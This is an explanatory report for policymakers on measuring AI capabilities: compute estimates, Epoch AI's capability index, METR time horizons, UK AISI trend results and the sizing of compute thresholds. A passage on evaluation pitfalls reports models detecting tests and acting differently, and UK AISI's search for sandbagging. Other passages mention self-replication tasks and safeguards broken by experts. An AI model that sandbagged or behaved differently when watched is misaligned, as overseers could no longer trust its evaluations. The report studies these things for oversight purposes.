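| Training compute | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The high estimate is six times the low one, but the guesses are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. If their errors are independent, a reasonable range is a factor of about 1.7 either side of 1.9 × 10²⁶. But they may not be. For example, an analyst who is wrong about which data centre the developer used will probably get both the chips and the training time wrong.

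Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, an error of a factor of 1.7 equals about four months of growth, which hardly affects a trend over a decade. The error matters much more when a law imposes duties at a particular amount of compute and a model is close to that amount.

The latest estimates are correspondingly vague. One guess, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, is around 10²⁷ FLOP for its Mythos Preview model, about 26 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. This is speculative because Anthropic has not published the inputs. Governments still use such estimates because they have nothing better. When UK AISI studied whether larger models are more persuasive, it used Epoch AI's compute estimates for companies' unpublished models.

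### Epoch AI's capability index

Compute measures what went into a model. To compare what came out, Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A simple average would not work, because few models have taken every benchmark and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers, and Epoch AI borrows their solution, item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

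expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as ability increases.

Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. The formula puts A about 14 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 14 below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 28 points apart. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore 14 points more capable than A and should score about 94% on the easy benchmark. Model A makes this comparison possible because it took both tests.

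Epoch AI does this for all its models and benchmarks at once, and estimates the slopes too. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about ability. It gives each model an average estimate and a 90% interval. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values are arbitrary, so GPT-5's roughly 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable.

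Because their slopes differ, two benchmarks can give very different impressions of the same progress. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML goes from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI it goes from 25% to 72%, so someone who follows only that benchmark would think AI had suddenly improved a great deal.

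Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162. OpenAI's best score has risen by at least 13 points a year since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5. On a benchmark where GPT-5 would score 50%, GPT-6 Astra would score 78% if the benchmark had the same slope as WeirdML, or 97% if it had the same slope as ARC-AGI.

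Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with a record 170, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering, with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164. A department worried about software security would therefore pick a different "best model" than a department interested in scientific research. A two-point lead overall is also too small to base a policy on.

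*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it, though Epoch AI has full rights over the index. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration, it found one on each of three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

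A high index score also doesn't show that a model can do an employee's work well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had by then taken the top two places on the index.

### METR's time horizon

A score of 166 points is hard to explain to a minister. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI capabilities in terms of human work. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. If several succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For example, if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task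 counts as two hours long.

AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

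Real curves can be shallower than that. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but an 80% horizon of just over one hour. An official who wants to know what a department could safely hand over to AI should ask for the 80% figure, though even 80% reliability would be too low for payroll. METR can't yet estimate a 99% horizon, which it thinks would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths (METR, 2026).

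A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may consistently complete some of them and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

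METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve. The results vary a lot because so few of the tasks are long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. On this set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from two hours and 50 minutes to just over 12 hours.

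Even that interval covers only some of the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated how much each of its modelling choices could affect the results for the strongest AI models at the time.

| Source of doubt | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Little change for most models, 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
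| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |

The published interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. METR had also just corrected a calculation mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Most of these corrections lower the horizons, but counting people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, would raise them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the increase would be 28–47%.

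The growth rate of models' time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR overestimated every task's length by half, each model's horizon would be too long by half, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Changing the set of tasks has a larger effect. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the old and new intervals overlap.

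METR originally found that the length of tasks AI models could finish doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The old set of tasks could not have supported an estimate as long as a week, because METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

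Doublings also aren't equally hard at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. A jump from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Extrapolating the trend to tasks that last months assumes that difficulty will keep rising with length as it has so far, and nobody has tasks long enough to check this.

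The measure also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. A minister's claim that AI can do "a week's work" therefore needs to specify that this refers to software tasks.

### UK AISI's two years of tests

Governments also publish their own figures. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. UK AISI used software to mark short questions and hacking exercises, and other AI models to grade longer answers such as laboratory instructions. It also tested whether models could carry out multi-step attacks in a few simulated networks, had experts attack models' safeguards, and ran uplift studies.

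| Subject | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks of an hour or more | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |
| Expert time to break biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

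The length of hacking tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every eight months, based on METR's method and experts' estimates of task length. UK AISI treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster. In 2025, it saw a model complete an expert-level hacking task for the first time, but models still had low success rates on the later steps of a simulated attack.

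The self-replication result also needs careful interpretation, because the tasks were simplified pieces of what a model would have to do to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. If a model had to get through four independent stages in a row, with a 60% chance at each, it would succeed only 13% of the time. The models were also worse at the later stages than the early ones, and UK AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

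Some of the biology figures sound larger than they are. UK AISI found that the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts on difficult open-ended questions. The experts scored 38% in biology, so 60% higher means a score of about 61%, or 23 percentage points more. In one of the uplift studies, people without a scientific background tried to write instructions for recovering a virus, and those with AI help had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible version (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the group with only the internet had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate. That would still be worrying, but it would be wrong to say in a briefing that people with AI help were "4.7 times as likely" to succeed.

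UK AISI broke the safeguards of every system it tested. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours in the time this took is encouraging, but it involves only two models and one heavily defended subject. Basic attacks that anyone could find worked on other recent systems. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, which suggests that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much work a company puts into them.

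UK AISI relied on outside data to estimate how far openly available models lag behind the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis's index implied a gap of about four months, while METR's time horizons implied up to eight. UK AISI suspects the estimates differ because developers of open models may tune them for popular benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. A government estimating how long it has to prepare for a dangerous capability to spread should use both numbers.

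The main limitation UK AISI admits is that it may be underestimating what models can do. It often couldn't retrain them, and it did not always build the best tools around them or give them as much computing time as they could use. A less obvious limitation is that many of its charts show the best result so far, so the line can never fall, even if most new models are no better than the last.

UK AISI aims to publish regular editions, and it will need to because its figures will soon be out of date. If the hacking trend continued at one doubling every eight months, the "over an hour" that UK AISI reported for mid-2025 would be more than four hours by the end of 2026. At a pace closer to METR's latest figure, it would be more than a day.

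### How a correct number misleads

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near its maximum. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI reports that frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score higher by answering correctly. An official who saw only MMLU scores would conclude that progress had stopped. METR's tasks have the same problem. In February, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set as nearly saturated, a month after releasing it.

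Leaked questions raise scores, but it is hard to prove that this has happened. Most of METR's tasks are private, but some are public, with a request not to train on them. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from about 12 hours to a little over seven. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few AI research tasks, on which the model did far better than its predecessor. METR's analyst believes the results are genuine because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and because Opus 4.6 is also good at similar tasks elsewhere. That seems likelier, but a group can reassure readers by publishing both figures, as METR did.

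A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Models need a "scaffold", software that lets them use tools and work in steps, and a better scaffold can raise the score. UK AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for hacking tasks and raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points. The new scaffold also matched an earlier level of performance with about 13% of the computing budget. An attacker with months to spend would presumably achieve larger gains. Testers who report that a model "cannot" do something should therefore also report how much time and money they spent trying.

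Some models can detect that they are being tested, which could make them behave better or worse. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. It found no written reasoning about underperforming, although in a few cases models detected the test and acted differently. These results are only partly reassuring about the models of 2025, because a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasoning might have gone unnoticed. Models can also sandbag when told to, and the detection tools worked less well on harder tasks.

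The tests also favour work that a computer can mark. METR's November update included some tasks that required judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review story, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. A ministry forecasting jobs in software testing may be able to rely on the main trend, but one that wants to know whether AI can run a research programme should pay more attention to the judgement tasks, though there are still only a few.

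Public results lag behind the models developers have. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, and a round of tests usually takes at least one or two weeks. By the time the estimate is published, the developer may be using a stronger model internally. METR also skips some models. Its list of recent models without a horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record. It is therefore safer to write "the best model tested" than "the best model".

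Outsiders can learn about internal models only if developers give them access. Leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone is not enough. A case from that November supports this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had a high level of access and could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

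According to Newsroom America, METR's assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Readers can't check most of the reasons for this conclusion. Even the people who saw everything were unsure, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR handled this well by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Officials can give its conclusion some weight because METR has a reputation to lose, but they should treat it as expert testimony rather than a repeatable measurement.

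Finally, results go out of date while officials are still circulating them. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a figure published in a policy paper seven months after the test will be too low by a factor of nearly four, much more than the factor of two that METR usually allows for uncertainty. Officials often ask for a more precise number when a more recent one would help them more.

### A sample briefing

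A group can avoid most of these problems by putting the range, the date and the conditions in the same paragraph as the finding, so that anyone who quotes the finding also sees them. The example below uses the reported result for GPT-6 Astra, assumes a 40-hour working week, and applies METR's usual factor of two in each direction.

The best publicly available AI models that METR has tested have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 hours. The true figure could reasonably be from 20 to 80 hours, and the tasks that models can complete reliably are much shorter. METR published this estimate on 20 November 2026, and it will probably be out of date by the end of March 2027, because task length has recently been doubling about every four months. The estimate covers self-contained tasks that software can mark, and the same generation of models did worse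 than people on tasks that required judgement. It would fall if models did much worse on unpublished tasks, or if timing more people showed that the longest tasks take less time than METR assumed. It would rise if better tools improved the same models' performance, or if a developer released a stronger model.

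## Showing what a policy would do: training-compute thresholds worked through

A minister who knows what AI can do may next ask what a particular law would do about it, such as how many developers a compute threshold would cover. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. Epoch AI might answer the question and also point out that "keeping the scope limited will require elevating the threshold". The calculation takes only a list of models, a growth rate and some arithmetic, so an official can follow every step and see which steps depend on judgement.

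### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold was still in the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

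The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

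California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above it has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a full safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines a 10²⁶ compute threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue is much easier to establish than training compute because companies already record it in their accounts.

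Europe's training-compute threshold has been in dispute for over a year. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

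### Counting the developers

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The list stops around mid-2025, before Grok 4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI gives its reason for including each model, so others can check the list. Twelve developers made these models. For each developer, the table shows the largest model for which Epoch AI estimates training compute.

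| Developer | Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
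| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

Google's true position is probably higher, because Epoch AI has no estimate for eight of the 33 models, all of them from Google or OpenAI. It included Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, based on the model's performance and Google's ample hardware. Inflection is a borderline case because Epoch AI counts models at or above 10²⁵, while the Act says "greater than", so the presumption would not cover a model at exactly 10²⁵.

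The next table shows which developers would cross a threshold if every training-compute estimate were halved or doubled. It covers the 25 models that have an estimate.

| Estimates | Models above 10²⁵ | Developers above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | Developers above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 16 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| As published | 25 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubled | 27 or more | 13 or more | 4 | 4 |

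If true training compute is half the estimates, NVIDIA, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection all fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵, and Mistral stays above it by 5%. If it is double, Alibaba also passes the European threshold, with Qwen-2.5 72B, and OpenAI and Meta pass the American one. In the doubled case, the count above 10²⁵ is a minimum, because Epoch AI knows of 22 more models that are probably, but not certainly, below that threshold.

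A factor of two is a modest error to test for in a single model's compute estimate. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its wider database, Epoch AI calls a record "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of three. But the errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, so the total is more reliable than any one entry. There is also little reason to halve Inflection's figure, since the company published it itself.

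The EU AI Office should be able to get better numbers than an outside group can, because the Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will. An outside group could give the Office its list of borderline models, and the Office could ask the developers how much compute each model used.

### Projecting the count

Suppose that every developer's largest training run grows by the same factor, g, each year. The number of developers above a threshold T after t years is then the number that are above a lower threshold today:

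developers above T after t years = developers above T ÷ gᵗ today

The result depends heavily on g. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. More recent evidence on hardware suggests a lower figure. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Developers can outpace chip sales for a while by training for longer or by using a larger share of the world's chips, but not indefinitely. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks total growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

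At 2.5-fold growth, the developers above 10²⁶ in mid-2026 are the five in the first table that were above 4 × 10²⁵ in mid-2025. Repeating the calculation for later years and for fivefold growth gives the following numbers of developers above 10²⁶.

| Yearly growth | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 or more |
| Fivefold | 2 | 8 | 13 or more | 14 or more |

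The later figures are minimums because the list of smaller models is incomplete. Halving every estimate would only delay the same counts by about nine months at the slower growth rate and five months at the faster one. So a forecast three years ahead depends more on the growth rate than on the estimate for any particular model.

The assumption that all the developers keep pace is clearly false. Inflection lost most of its team to Microsoft in 2024, and a company such as Aramco may not want to keep up with xAI. The method also leaves out newcomers. These errors partly cancel out. An analyst who knows the companies could still do better by giving each one its own growth rate, but readers would then have a dozen more guesses to check.

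### Solving for the threshold

The same table gives the threshold for any chosen number of developers. To cover exactly five, the threshold has to fall between the fifth-largest run, 5.0 × 10²⁵, and the sixth-largest, 3.6 × 10²⁵, so a round figure is 4 × 10²⁵. To cover eight, it has to be about 2 × 10²⁵. To keep the number of developers constant over time, the threshold has to rise as fast as the training runs grow.

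| Developers covered | Threshold in mid-2025 | Mid-2028, 2.5-fold growth | Mid-2028, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ |

One growth rate is twice the other, and over three years that gap compounds to a factor of eight. A government that fixed its 2028 threshold now could easily cover far more or far fewer companies than it intended. It would face much less uncertainty if it reviewed the threshold every year.

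Whether the number should be five or eight is a policy choice that can't be derived from the data, so the analyst has to get the number from the official or show several options. Going from eight to five in mid-2025 would have exempted Zhipu, ByteDance and Mistral. Mistral is French, and France was among the countries asking for a higher threshold. If the analyst picks the number without saying so, a decision about which companies to regulate will look like a technical detail.

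One way to think about how many developers a threshold should cover is to look at the regulator's staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to begin. That is three people per developer if the law covers 12 developers, and about seven if it covers five. An analyst can calculate these ratios and ask the unit how long an assessment takes, but the Commission has to decide whether to supervise fewer companies or hire more people.

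### Two published forecasts

Epoch AI's main published study, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), counts models rather than developers. Its acknowledgements list an official at DSIT for support and input throughout the project. The method first projects the largest training run of each future year from spending, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counts how many exceed a given threshold.

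The median projection was 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, a conservative scenario gave about 10 and an aggressive one about 80. Epoch AI also tested the approach by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of models in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average across four thresholds.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar forecast a month earlier. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in a US export rule that the Trump administration has since dropped. They also expected each year to add more models than the last.

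At least the lower part of the projected range looks realistic for the 10²⁵ threshold. The 33 models Epoch AI counted appeared between March 2023 and mid-2025, or about 15 a year. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 20 a year from mid-2025, and reaching 306 would take nearly 80. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months, which would put the count well ahead of the 20-a-year pace.

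The forecasts for 10²⁶ are harder to judge, and they may be too high. Kumar and Manning assumed that compute would grow 4.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI's median scenario used 4.6-fold. But Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI has a figure, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, hardly more than Grok-3. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that is right, the largest run grew less than threefold between early 2025 and mid-2026, whereas growth of 4.6-fold a year would have made it almost nine times larger. Grok-3 was unusually large for its time, though, which makes later growth look slower than it was.

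OpenAI also broke its earlier pattern with GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend. Still, Anthropic's spending on compute has recently been growing fourfold a year, so larger runs may simply have arrived later than forecast.

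Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit a regulator with a fixed staff, but one company's training run could change its competitors' legal duties. When Grok-3 came out, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵. OpenAI could not have known this in advance. And if the developer of the largest model kept its training compute secret, nobody outside the company could tell exactly where the threshold was.

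### What to count

An analyst also has to decide what counts as a "model". Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. The Commission's guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Few companies that adapt someone else's model will use that much compute. A rule that counted every fine-tuned version separately could produce a total several times larger without covering any more developers of large models.

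The laws also count more kinds of compute than a quick estimate does. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer used 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the main run and 3.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over California's threshold. None of the three laws counts the compute that a released model uses to answer questions, although many models give better answers when they use more of it.

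Public lists omit undisclosed models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act may cover models a company keeps in-house. Lists may also include models the Act doesn't cover because their developers don't offer them in the EU. Epoch AI's list is also less complete for models further below the frontier. When Epoch made its 2025 projection, it knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough for the dataset behind its forecasts. These omissions hardly affect forecasts for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but they could make a forecast for a much lower threshold several times too small.

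None of the projections allow for developers reacting to the law. A company that expects to finish training a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ to avoid the duties. An analyst can flag this possibility by reporting how many models are within, say, 20% of the threshold.

### Is compute a good stand-in for risk?

Critics object that training compute is too weak an indicator of how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming benchmarks, and Epoch AI places o1 above the threshold. The 33 models include three video generators and no biology models, although a specialised biology model might be more useful than a video generator to someone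 designing a pathogen.

The case against a fixed threshold also gets stronger with time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and Epoch AI cites estimates that this efficiency improves 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025 would take between 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2028. A government would have to lower its threshold to keep covering models with that capability, but raise it to keep the number of covered companies small. Under the AI Act, the Commission must account for "algorithmic improvements", but the Act's aim that the threshold reflect the state of the art fits raising it better than lowering it.

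Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter, which regulators can apply before there is a model to test. Compute is also hard to understate by much if an inspector can see the chip records, while a benchmark score is easier to manipulate. The models that surprise their developers with new abilities are usually among the largest.

This reply works better for the EU than for the American states, because the Commission can add a dangerous model below its threshold and remove a harmless one above it. California and New York have no comparable way to add a small model. But the Commission has to notice a small model before adding it, and it has 36 evaluators for the whole market. The threshold seems reasonable for deciding whom to examine first, but weak as the only test of who has duties.

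An analyst can report this dispute fairly without settling it. For each proposed threshold, the analyst can count two kinds of error: models above the threshold that do poorly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and models below it that do well. Suppose a threshold of 10²⁵ produced ten errors of the first kind and two of the second, while a threshold of 10²⁶ produced one of the first and nine of the second. Officials could then decide whether it is worse to impose requirements on a harmless model or to miss a dangerous one. An analyst who wrote that the threshold "fails to capture risk" or is "a proven proxy" would be making that decision for them.

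### The same result in three forms

The calculation for five developers can appear in a report as a finding, a policy consequence or a policy recommendation.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | In mid-2025, 12 developers had trained a model with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Five of them had passed 4 × 10²⁵. |
| Policy consequence | If the EU wants its threshold to cover only the five largest developers in mid-2028, it will have to raise it to between 6 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on how fast training runs grow. |
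| Policy recommendation | The EU should raise its threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2028, so that the AI Office can concentrate on the five largest developers. |

The finding describes only the past and doesn't mention a law. The policy consequence adds a rule and a goal, but the words "if the EU wants" leave the choice of goal to the reader. The recommendation replaces "if" with "should" and presents the goal as a reason. It also replaces the range with a single number, because a government can't adopt a range, and so omits the uncertainty about growth.

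Deleting the "if" clause turns the second form into the third. "The EU will have to raise its threshold" doesn't contain "should", but it takes for granted the goal of covering only five companies, which a reader might reject. Small words can also add a judgment to a finding. "Only five developers" suggests that the law covers too few, and "as many as 12" suggests that it covers too many.

Epoch AI's 2025 study mostly stays in the second form. It concludes that a fixed threshold "would require either a scaling of regulatory capacity, or dynamic thresholds", without recommending one over the other. The conclusion leaves out other options, such as adding a revenue test, as California and New York have done, or keeping every developer on the list and examining most of them less closely.

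A statement of a policy's effects can also be one-sided even when it is accurate. An official deciding whether to raise the threshold needs to know both that it would reduce the AI Office's workload and that it would free some companies from their duties. In mid-2025, a threshold of 4 × 10²⁵ would have left the Office with five developers to supervise instead of 12. The other seven (Zhipu, ByteDance, Mistral, NVIDIA, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection) would have had no presumption of systemic risk to rebut.

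## Where analysis ends and advocacy begins

Officials can't tell analysis from advocacy just by looking for recommendations, although several measurement groups use recommendations to separate the two. An adviser can campaign for a policy without writing "should" by leaving out some of its effects, and someone who openly recommends it may still report every fact against it.

### Rules that groups set themselves

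Epoch AI may point out a policy's consequences, but may not recommend or lobby for a policy. This rule restricts the organisation more than its staff. In June 2025 its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that staff "are encouraged to offer their personal opinions". The current policy acknowledges that staff have diverse opinions but no longer includes that encouragement. The organisation is also neutral on whether AI progress is good, and it takes on projects that could speed progress up or slow it down.

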